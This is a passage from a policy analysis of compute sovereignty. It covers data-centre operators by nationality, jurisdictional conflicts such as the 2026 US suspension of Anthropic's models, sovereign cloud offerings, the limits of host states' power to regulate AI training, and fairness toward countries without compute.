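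Hawkins and colleagues argue that which level matters depends on what a government wants. Attracting data centres, whether domestically or foreign owned, can make the supply of compute more secure, though they use electricity, water and land. Attracting foreign-owned data centres does little for a government that mainly fears a foreign order to cut off service.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

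*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of sites than the census and tries to allow for their size. It draws on public information about 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including supercomputers and projects still being planned. It records the nationality of each project's operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

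American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment of $360 billion. Among projects that the sources described as having AI uses, the American share was 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value.

The second figure in each pair weights projects by reported cost, so a $1 billion site counts as much as a hundred $10 million sites. Richardson and colleagues used cost as a substitute for computing power because few owners publish chip numbers. Cost probably tracks computing power better at AI sites, where chips make up most of the cost, than at ordinary data centres, where buildings and power equipment take a larger share. The weighting also treats planned projects the same as working ones, and many projects had no published cost.

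The most serious gap is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which account for 36 per cent of the investment. American operators' share of the investment could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84 per cent, if all of them are. Their share was about 75 per cent among projects with a known operator. For AI projects, the range is 56 to 81 per cent.

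The data on China are also thin. Data centres operated by Chinese companies, including those in China, accounted for only 5 per cent of the recorded investment and almost none of the investment in AI projects. In the second census, Chinese companies ran 30 per cent of the accelerator regions. Richardson and colleagues note that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers.

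Their search method may have made this worse. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. An English question in those terms is likely to find projects that governments have publicised and miss ordinary commercial sites.

One paper concludes that foreign operators accounted for about 53 per cent of the investment, but this figure counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Counting them as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49 per cent and raises the domestic share from 11 to about 15 per cent. The foreign share is still more than three times the domestic share.

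Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They started with a figure from the market research company Synergy Research Group, that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil. They then added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent. With the share for AI projects, the total is 80 per cent.

The two parts of this sum are not directly comparable, because Synergy's figure is for hyperscale data centres, whereas the 775 projects include public supercomputers and small national sites. The total is probably too high because Chinese data are missing. Epoch AI nevertheless reached a similar figure from chip sales: five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

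Among host countries with an identified American or Chinese operator, 26 had only American operators, eight had only Chinese operators, and five (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both. Countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, though some owners may not have announced one. Every AI project with available information about its GPUs used American designs.

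Richardson and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, but their data end in the third quarter of 2024 and so exclude the large Gulf projects announced in 2025.

### How two states can claim the same machine

Suppose Microsoft runs a cluster in the Netherlands. The Dutch government has territorial jurisdiction over the cluster, and the American government has nationality jurisdiction over Microsoft. International law recognises both claims, and neither automatically overrides the other.

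The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, even data stored abroad, when American authorities serve them with a valid warrant or similar order. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. It requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. It has no exception for data held abroad, but it does not specify how far the duty extends to a company's foreign subsidiaries.

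European data-protection law can forbid a transfer that an American order requires, so a company may have to break one law to obey the other. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Control also depends on how well each government can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates, and what agreements exist between the states.

Both governments can put pressure on Microsoft. The Dutch government could send police to the site or withdraw its permits. The American government could fine the company or prosecute its managers. A serious conflict with their home government would harm most large companies more than losing one foreign site, so the home state has an advantage if neither side will compromise.

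### Reading data and stopping a training run

The CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to evidence. They could use it to find out who rented the Dutch cluster, and perhaps to obtain a customer's training data or the files of a finished model. It doesn't authorise them to halt a training run or to require a developer to get permission before starting one.

The Chinese law might cover more, because "intelligence work" is a loose term that could include interfering with a customer's computing job. But it doesn't set up a system for approving or refusing training runs either. A home state that wanted such a system would need another legal basis, such as export controls or a new law on AI.

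The table compares what the host state, the provider's home state and the chip vendor's home state can each do, assuming that these are three different states and that each has passed the necessary laws.

| Aim | Host state | Provider's home state | Chip vendor's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site | Can enter by force | Needs the host's consent | Needs the host's consent |
| Read a customer's files | Can seize them, but they may be encrypted | Can order the provider to hand them over | Has no direct way |
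| Stop a training run | Can close the site or cut its power | Can order the provider to stop | Has no direct way once the chips are installed |
| Stop the site from growing | Can refuse permits | Can order the provider not to invest | Can refuse export licences for new chips |
| Guarantee that a run continues | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

The host state can stop a training run but cannot guarantee that one will continue. It can require an audit before training begins, for example, and enforce the rule by closing any site that ignores it. To do this, it needs to know that a run is taking place, which is harder if the provider keeps the relevant records at its headquarters abroad.

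Hosting is less useful to a government that wants its own researchers to have reliable access to computing power. If the provider's home state ordered it to stop serving them, the provider could disable the cluster remotely. The host could then seize the machines, but it might not be able to restart them without the provider's software, credentials and staff.

### The American order of June 2026

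The United States used this kind of home-state power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

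The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Reports that foreign users lost access are correct but incomplete.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

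The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because weaker models could identify the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

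The order applied according to who the users were and made no exception for servers abroad. Anthropic also offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centres in many countries. A government that hosted one of those data centres could not have used its territorial jurisdiction to keep the models available. Foreign governments also had little time to react, because Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time and announced the suspension the same day.

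Washington can also use informal pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode concerned access to finished models, so it doesn't prove that the government could stop a training run abroad in the same way. Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, which left its legal basis untested in court. Such an order would have had little effect on a model that foreign users had already downloaded and could run themselves. But the episode shows how quickly a home state can cut off a service in other countries when the company complies.

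### A campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE, the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi, shows how several states and companies can share control of one data centre. The partners announced that the Emirati company G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The site is part of a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The American and Emirati governments said they would jointly regulate access to the campus and reserve it for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud companies.

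The chips need American export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the full terms. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites an earlier New York Times report that an Emirati company, probably G42, had agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

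The site doesn't fit neatly into the three levels that Hawkins and colleagues use, because its owner and its operators have different nationalities. The land and the building company are Emirati, while the operators and the chip vendor are American. *Sorting for Sovereignty*, by 10fconsortium, describes the project and the Saudi company HUMAIN as running largely American chips and models.

The UAE could close the campus or cut off its electricity. The United States could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work, or refuse licences for more chips. If both governments have to approve a cloud company before it can use the campus, the UAE cannot decide alone who trains models on its territory.

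Lehdonvirta has suggested that countries with compute could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. The comparison is weaker for a host that depends on imported chips. An oil state that nationalised its wells could go on selling oil for decades, but a government that seized an AI data centre would have trouble replacing the chips, which lose much of their value within a few years.

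Hosting still gives the UAE some bargaining power. American companies cannot easily move a finished site, and the United States has an interest in keeping the Gulf states from turning to Chinese suppliers. But the UAE would use this power in negotiations with Washington, which is very different from controlling the site through its own laws.

### What sovereign clouds change

European governments have long worried that American authorities could read data held by American cloud companies. Lawfare reports that the main fear is now that these companies will stop serving European customers, including those that run critical infrastructure. Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" services that they say give customers more control.

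The first versions, from 2020 onwards, offered data residency, which means storing a customer's data within a chosen territory. This does little to limit the reach of the CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the data is stored.

In a Stanford HAI brief, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main AI sovereignty products of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. They found that these products can increase local control over infrastructure and data, but often change how a country depends on the companies without ending that dependence.

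In the simplest kind of sovereign cloud, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access whenever they like. Microsoft then can't read the stored data, so the data would be of little use to anyone who orders Microsoft to hand it over. But Microsoft could still close the account or switch off the machines.

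Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU data-protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues see these promises as an admission that the services remain exposed to American law. Washington can order a suspension only if it has power over the company.

In a second kind of sovereign cloud, a local company runs the machines. American authorities then have less power over the people running them, particularly if the company does no business in the United States. The local company may still rely on the American company for software and security updates, and the service would deteriorate without them.

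Amazon has gone further in Europe by building a cloud that is isolated from the rest of its infrastructure. This makes the service harder to disrupt from abroad, but Amazon still owns it, so the American government can give orders to the parent company.

Most of these features protect data. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, and says that in digital policy this has mainly meant controlling flows of data. A government can have strong control over data flows but very little over which models developers train.

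Some features could make regulation harder. Encryption that hides a customer's work from Microsoft also hides it from any regulator that relies on Microsoft's reports. Microsoft could still report how much compute the customer used.

Nvidia sells a different kind of sovereignty, based on what it calls AI factories. These are ready-made computing centres that a domestic company, often a telecoms operator, runs in its own country. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, including Armenia, Ecuador and Vietnam. They cite a report that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

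Nvidia promises that data will stay in the host country, beyond the legal reach of foreign authorities. That promise is more believable when the operator is Ecuador's Telconet than when it is Microsoft. But the host country still depends on the United States for chips. For example, American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

CIO Dive, summarising the brief, adds that switching from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would be costly for a customer. All three companies are American, so switching would not change the vendor's nationality. OpenAI's sovereign product may give a country better access to advanced models, but it gives no further control over the systems behind them.

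### The case for managed interdependence

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that governments should not expect full control. Their report, from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, concludes that almost no country can be self-sufficient in everything AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. Trying to be self-sufficient could fragment markets and leave governments with expensive data centres that few people use.

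They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on at each stage, reduce the dependencies it can afford to reduce, and spread the rest among several suppliers and allies. It would also insist on technical standards that make it easier to move work between providers.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutes, and TSMC also funds Brookings. The report discloses this and denies that donations influenced its findings. The concentration of the chip industry strongly supports the report's claim about self-sufficiency. However, its warnings about the drawbacks of sovereignty deserve more scrutiny, because the donors would lose business if governments excluded foreign suppliers.

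CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly argues that sovereign infrastructure has a poor record and often becomes a stranded investment (on the website The Republic of Agora, 2025). Its examples are Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and an early version of Cloud Deutschland.

Two European projects are weak evidence for such a general claim. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks in 12 per cent of their 775 projects. The share was 25 per cent in France and the Netherlands and 30 per cent in Malaysia. These figures show that data-centre projects often run into trouble, but they don't compare sovereign projects with foreign-run ones.

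CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a stronger reason for accepting some dependence. Countries behind the technological frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it. A hospital system that waits years for a domestic cloud goes without AI in the meantime.

The European Union is considering a more restrictive approach in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposal has four sovereignty tiers with different requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep non-European providers from running the infrastructure for sensitive work. The EU would use its territorial power to change who operates the data centres, so that their location and their provider's nationality match more often.

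ICLE, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, opposes excluding providers by nationality. It argues that existing data-protection and procurement rules would manage the risk better, and that Europe should concentrate on faster permits, larger grids and more investment. Those measures would bring more data centres to Europe but would not reduce a foreign government's power over the companies that run them.

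Managed interdependence has the same weakness if a government diversifies only by company. Dividing its work among Amazon, Microsoft and Google would protect it if one of them failed or raised prices, but all three are subject to American orders. To guard against those orders, it would need a provider from another country. It would also be exposed to American chip controls unless it used Chinese chips, currently the only alternative, or already had enough chips installed.

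Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI as one way to keep more options open. An organisation running a suitable downloaded model on its own machines in June 2026 could have kept working through the suspension of Fable 5, but it would still have needed a foreign vendor to replace those machines when they wore out.

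## What can each group of states regulate through compute, and what by other means?

A host government has only partial control over a foreign company's data centre, but that may be enough to enforce some rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute different powers to each of their three groups of countries. Countries in the Compute North could set conditions when a developer brings a model to a local cloud region for training, and so influence which AI systems reach the world market. Countries in the Compute South could decide which systems run on local machines, but would have less influence over how developers build them. Countries in the Compute Desert would have neither power, because their people use services that companies develop and run abroad.

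The paper suggests that the powers gained by hosting compute would matter most to states with no other leverage over AI companies. It notes that the United States has authority over the developers, and that the European Union controls a market in which they want to sell.

### One rule in three countries

Suppose the Netherlands, Brazil and Kenya each pass a law requiring an independent audit of the data and algorithms before any training run of more than 10^25 operations. The audit is the paper's example, with a threshold added.

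The Dutch law would have hardware to apply to, since in 2023 the Netherlands had two cloud regions with A100s, one of which also had H100s. The government could order cloud companies to refuse any job above the threshold of 10^25 operations unless the customer had a certificate, and could close a site that ignored the order. How often jobs would exceed the threshold depends on the size of the clusters, which the companies don't publish. A developer would reach it in two weeks with 20,000 H100s but would need more than nine months with 1,000, and few developers would wait that long.

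However, the Netherlands may not be free to pass such a law. The first recital of the EU's AI Act says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows it. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties themselves, so a court might read this one narrowly. Even so, a national audit requirement could be challenged in any EU member state, and six of the 17 Compute North countries in 2023 were EU members.

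Brazil had one GPU region in 2023, which offered only V100s. Even 5,000 V100s would take 15 months to reach 10^25 operations, so a law requiring an audit before training runs of that size would probably have applied to nobody. Brazil may have received newer chips since then. It could instead require the audit before a finished model runs in a Brazilian data centre, but by then the developer has already trained the model and can use it elsewhere. Brazil could refuse to host the model, but it could change how the developer builds models only if the developer cared enough about Brazilian customers.

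Kenya had no cloud region from any of the six companies, so its law would have had no effect. That could change if Cassava installs GPUs there as planned, or if Microsoft and G42 revive their stalled project.

### When would a developer train somewhere else?

The obvious objection to the Dutch law is that a developer could avoid it by renting chips in another country. Moving would spare the developer the auditor's fee, any lost time, and the risk of showing trade secrets to outsiders. The move is worthwhile only if these benefits outweigh the difference in price, the work of transferring the data, and the trouble of complying with any law that restricts sending that data abroad.

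Transferring the data is usually quick. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. That much text takes up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 13 hours. Video would take much longer.

A run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 rented H100s lasts about 145 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs $174 million, and each idle day costs $1.2 million. If an audit costs $2 million and the next-best region is 5 per cent more expensive, moving costs an extra $8.7 million, so the developer saves money by moving if the audit would keep the chips idle for more than about five and a half days. If the other region is no more expensive, the auditor's fee alone makes moving cheaper. If it is 20 per cent more expensive, the top of the range that Lokshin found for production costs across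 countries, the threshold rises to 27 days.

The prices are only illustrative, but the delay clearly matters much more than the fee. A government could avoid most of the delay by auditing while the developer is still preparing the run, before it rents the chips.

The value of secrecy is harder to estimate. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expected companies to object to monitoring of their chips even if it revealed no private information, and compared this to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. An audit of data and algorithms would reveal far more than a record of chip use, and a developer that feared a leak might pay well over $8.7 million to avoid an audit.

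A company that owns its data centre can't leave so quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even the fastest country needs 22 months to get from project approval to the first working chips. But a hyperscaler with sites in several countries can train its models elsewhere and use its Dutch chips to answer customers' requests. The law would then change what the Dutch chips do but not how the company trains its models. Only a developer with a single suitable site would be unable to move its training this way.

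A host state therefore has the most power over training when developers have few other places to train. The United States is in this position because it has most of the machines large enough for frontier training, and it also has authority over most of the developers. The Netherlands has less power as a host because nearly any developer able to train there could train somewhere else. Hosting gives the least additional power to small northern states, even though they need it most.

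Large AI developers will use chips abroad when they have a strong reason, as Chinese companies did when they turned to Southeast Asian data centres after the American export controls. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies renting capacity overseas. It also cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing would be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026. Losing access to the best chips is a much heavier burden than an audit, so their move doesn't prove that an audit would drive developers away.

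The American response also bypassed the host states, as Washington decided which customers could make large-scale use of the chips on their territory. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the licensing rule of November 2026 as an attempt to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia then suspended some sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, apparently until it learned how customers could get licences. Malaysia's trade minister said companies wanting to stay in the market must follow the American rules, according to The Thaiger.

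### Inference is harder to move but easy to serve from abroad

A developer can train a model anywhere, but some services have to run near their users. São Paulo is about 7,600 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a request and its reply spend at least 76 milliseconds in transit. That delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation, where people usually answer each other within about 200 milliseconds, but it makes little difference to a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply. Some banks and hospitals also have to keep their data in the country. A government that hosts compute has real influence over services like these.

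For most other services, a state has much less power through the data centres it hosts. If Brazil banned a model from Brazilian data centres, the company could serve Brazilians from Virginia with a slightly longer delay. To stop that, Brazil would have to block the service, for example through internet providers, app stores or payment companies. Kenya could do the same even if it hosted no AI chips.

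In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, which it could do whether or not OpenAI's servers were there. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month, until it had made changes that the authority accepted.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues are right that a southern state can decide what runs in its data centres, but this is a weaker power than deciding which AI systems its people can use. The power to decide what people can use comes mostly from a state's ordinary authority over business done in the country, which states in the Compute Desert also have.

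### Laws that count compute without hosting it

Under the EU AI Act, a model offered in the EU is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, wherever the developer is based and wherever the training took place. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The provisions on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

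A developer that moved a training run from the Netherlands to Virginia would still have these duties if it wanted to sell in Europe. The Act uses compute as a rough way to identify the most capable models, and it would work the same way if Europe had no data centres.

Hosting could still help with enforcement. The Commission depends largely on what the developer tells it about a training run in Virginia, and it cannot send inspectors there without American consent. If the run took place in Ireland, European authorities could compare the developer's figures with the cloud company's records.

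The Act's duties depend on a connection to the European market, so they largely do not apply to a company that trains a powerful model in the United States and uses it only there. A state that wanted to prevent such training would need authority over the data centre or the developer.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Prabhakar and colleagues point out that many of the binding rules come from individual states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

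The Californian definition does not mention where training takes place, so a developer in San Francisco that trains in Texas or Abu Dhabi has the same duties as one that trains in California. The state has strong leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, and relocating staff is much harder than renting chips in another region.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The law therefore relies on access to the state's market as well as authority over developers. Illinois also regulates the developer, wherever the chips are.

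These American laws require disclosure but, unlike the imaginary Dutch law, don't make developers get permission before training. But a developer can't avoid them by choosing a different cloud region.

### What can a small market demand?

A country like Kenya has no frontier developers and no large clusters, so it is left with regulating AI through access to its market. A developer will stay only if its profit there is greater than the cost of obeying the local rules, and that cost is often about the same whatever the size of the country.

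Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual sales, divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies, and keeps 20 per cent as profit. Suppose also that each government introduces a separate rule that costs the developer $10 million a year.

| Market | Share of world output (approximate) | Sales | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European Union | 18% | $3.6 billion | $720 million | $710 million |
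| Brazil | 2% | $400 million | $80 million | $70 million |
| Kenya | 0.1% | $20 million | $4 million | −$6 million |

The developer would accept the rule in Europe and Brazil but leave Kenya. The Kenyan figures are probably too high, because poorer countries buy less cloud computing than their share of the world economy would suggest.

If Kenya required the same safety documents as the EU, compliance would cost almost nothing because developers would already have produced them, and few companies would leave. Kenya would then have little say over what the documents contain. Its government could also set conditions for the AI systems it buys, although this would affect only companies that want those contracts.

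Brazil has more room to make its own rules. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) explains that a bill passed by the Senate would require AI developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used and pay the rights holders. These conditions on training don't depend on where it happened, but it isn't settled whether the bill would reach American developers. In early November 2026, the bill was still waiting for a committee's opinion in the lower house.

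Brazil has already influenced AI training through its data-protection law, although it had no training chips in the public cloud at the time of the first census. In July 2024 the national data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine for each day it failed to comply. The authority lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to give users more information and an easier way to object.

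Brazil is considering a competition bill for large digital platforms. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reports that the bill could cover a company with annual revenue of 50 billion reais worldwide (about $8.9 billion) or 5 billion reais in Brazil. The bill is not an AI law, but it depends on market access in the same way as market rules for AI. Foreign governments can retaliate against such rules.

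In July 2026 the United States announced a 25 per cent tariff on some Brazilian goods after an inquiry into Brazil's digital trade and electronic payments. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026), the announcement did not name Brazil's Big Tech competition bill, but 20 Republican members of Congress later asked for the bill to be included in trade talks. Brazil's lower house passed it anyway on 3 December, and it now needs the Senate's approval. A country with a smaller economy would find such pressure harder to resist.

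### Has any state used its territory to stop a training run?

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have used its power over a data centre to block a particular training run or attach conditions to it. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, because a government might settle the matter privately with the cloud company.

In October 2026, Finnish authorities halted work at two Google data centres. According to International Business Times' *Google's Massive Finland AI Bet is Facing Trouble* (2026), this was less than a month after Google announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres, clean energy and related infrastructure. The order shows that a host state can stop a hyperscaler from working on a site, but the order placed no conditions on any model, and Google could train in another country in the meantime.

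The most important government actions on AI so far have used powers other than jurisdiction over hardware in a state's own territory. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs, but not to seek approval for them. The June 2026 order suspending Anthropic's models relied on authority over the developer and applied to finished models. The November chip rule depends on control of the chip supply.

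After several years of proposals, the evidence for territorial power over training still comes from legal reasoning and comparisons with other industries. This record doesn't show that such power would fail, because host governments have had little reason to try it. Most are competing to attract data centres, and few have a law that requires approval before training.

### More computation after training

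Most legal thresholds count only the computation used to train a model. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation on each request, such as by having it reason longer or produce many answers and choose the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU, American and British instruments he compared do not count this computation. In his hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that can use more computation when answering.

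More computation at inference may not favour the Compute South, even though more of a model's capability would come from machines that run finished models. Long reasoning weakens the need for those machines to be local. When a model takes 30 seconds to answer, a user in São Paulo won't notice the 76 milliseconds that the request spends travelling to Virginia and back.

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern AI at inference and judges that 15 of them already use commercial products. His "currently deployable" rating means the technology is in use, not that a government could rely on it for enforcement. He assigned the ratings himself. A second person checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

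Only two of the 20 mechanisms are mainly about location. One restricts inference to chosen countries or regions, and the other records which region handled a request. Amazon and Google let customers choose among many regions, while Anthropic's own service offered a choice between the United States and anywhere in the world when Ansari checked in May 2026. A Dutch hospital that had to keep its data in the Netherlands could use Anthropic's models only through a cloud company's local region, if one was available. The records show where a provider received and routed a request, but they don't prove which machine answered it.

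The other mechanisms include checking customers' identities, filtering a model's answers, limiting how many requests a customer can make and suspending accounts. The company running the service can do all of this from its headquarters. A government can require these measures as a condition of doing business in its country, whether or not the country hosts any chips.

Ansari calls inference the only stage at which much of the world has effective regulatory leverage. He bases this on the North–South divide that Lehdonvirta and colleagues described, so his claim doesn't independently support theirs. He also overlooks market rules such as Brazil's, which can affect training too. But his list shows that a state without training chips could ask for many useful things, mostly from companies rather than data centres.

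All of this assumes that the company cooperates. Ansari found 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against an operator that has a state's resources and runs models on its own machines, and the other three only partly effective. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers are also out of reach, because no provider keeps records or filters answers.

### Training spread over several sites

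A host state has the most power over training when the whole run happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways in which runs are being spread across many places. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people or organisations contribute chips over the internet, and nobody is in overall control.

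Both rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites then combine what their copies have learned. This used to require very fast connections because the copies had to exchange updates constantly. Newer methods cut that communication by a factor of up to 500.

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained at sites on several continents that exchanged data about every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, a full copy of the model is 20 gigabytes. Sending one copy in 38 minutes requires about 70 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection.

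A state that hosts part of a distributed run can still close its own site, but the other sites can carry on. If a developer divides a run equally among four countries and one withdraws, the remaining three need a third more time to finish the work. The audit law would no longer give that country a veto over the run.

Developers could also use this method to avoid thresholds. If they divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among 11 cloud companies, each company would handle fewer than 10^25. Kryś and colleagues think that providers would struggle to detect this without sharing information, and that identity checks and monitoring are not developing fast enough to prevent it.

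*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller, who is more sceptical. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it would require total control over the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

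The warning is plausible for smaller models but less plausible for frontier models. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. If a developer split such a run across 50 sites, each would still draw 100 megawatts, about four times the 25 megawatts that complete servers with 20,000 H100s draw before cooling. Inspectors could find sites of that size, although they might not realise the sites were working on the same model.

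Decentralised training is much further behind. Training INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, and the model performed worse than others of its size. The leading decentralised training companies had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, around 2 per cent of what the hardware in Colossus cost. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because the new methods reduce communication but not the total computing a model needs.

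Distributed training can also stay within one country. Hyperscalers could connect distant American data centres through unused fibre-optic cables, which would help the United States overcome its shortage of power connections while keeping the whole training run under American jurisdiction.

### Cheaper training

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of about three each year according to Ansari. The table applies that rate to a capability that initially needs 10^25 operations, using the chip speeds assumed earlier.

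| Years later | Operations needed | Days on 1,000 V100s | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10^25 | 2,315 | 289 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 257 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 29 | 4 |

If the trend continues, a country with 1,000 V100s could host the training of such a model within four years. Countries in the Compute South could then require audits of training runs that were once possible only in the North. To cover those runs, they would have to lower the legal threshold from 10^25 operations to about 10^23. Many other countries would gain this power at the same time, so a developer who disliked the audit would have even more places to train its model.

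## Is it fair for a state's say over AI to depend on the compute it hosts?

Suppose the United States and a few other hosts agree on a rule for large training runs, and Kenya, which lacks the hardware for such runs, has no part in writing it. Kenya could complain about procedure, because nobody consulted it even though the models will affect Kenyans. It could complain about distribution, because the rule leaves it with few of the benefits of AI and too many of the burdens. Or it could complain about domination, because the hosts can change the terms whenever they like and can keep Kenya from ever becoming a host.

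A remedy for one of these complaints can leave the others unresolved. Free access to American models would improve distribution but give Kenya no vote. A vote that the hosts could ignore would improve procedure, but Kenya would still depend on the hosts.

### Rules written without the states they affect

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had joined all of them. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none, most of them in the Global South. These counts are a crude measure of exclusion, since signing a declaration gives a government little influence over any model, but the imbalance is large.

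Marie-Therese Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, argues that this exclusion matters. She says people and governments in the South can challenge arrangements that exclude them, explain the risks AI poses in their own societies, and offer other models of governance, such as cooperation among southern states. She also warns of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include southern representatives but keep the structures that harm their countries. In her view, including them is not enough if others have already decided which risks count.

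*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) includes an argument by a *Decolonial AI* co-author that governments copy AI policies from other jurisdictions, even where those policies don't fit the goals and constraints of developing countries. A country may therefore end up with a rule it had no part in writing.

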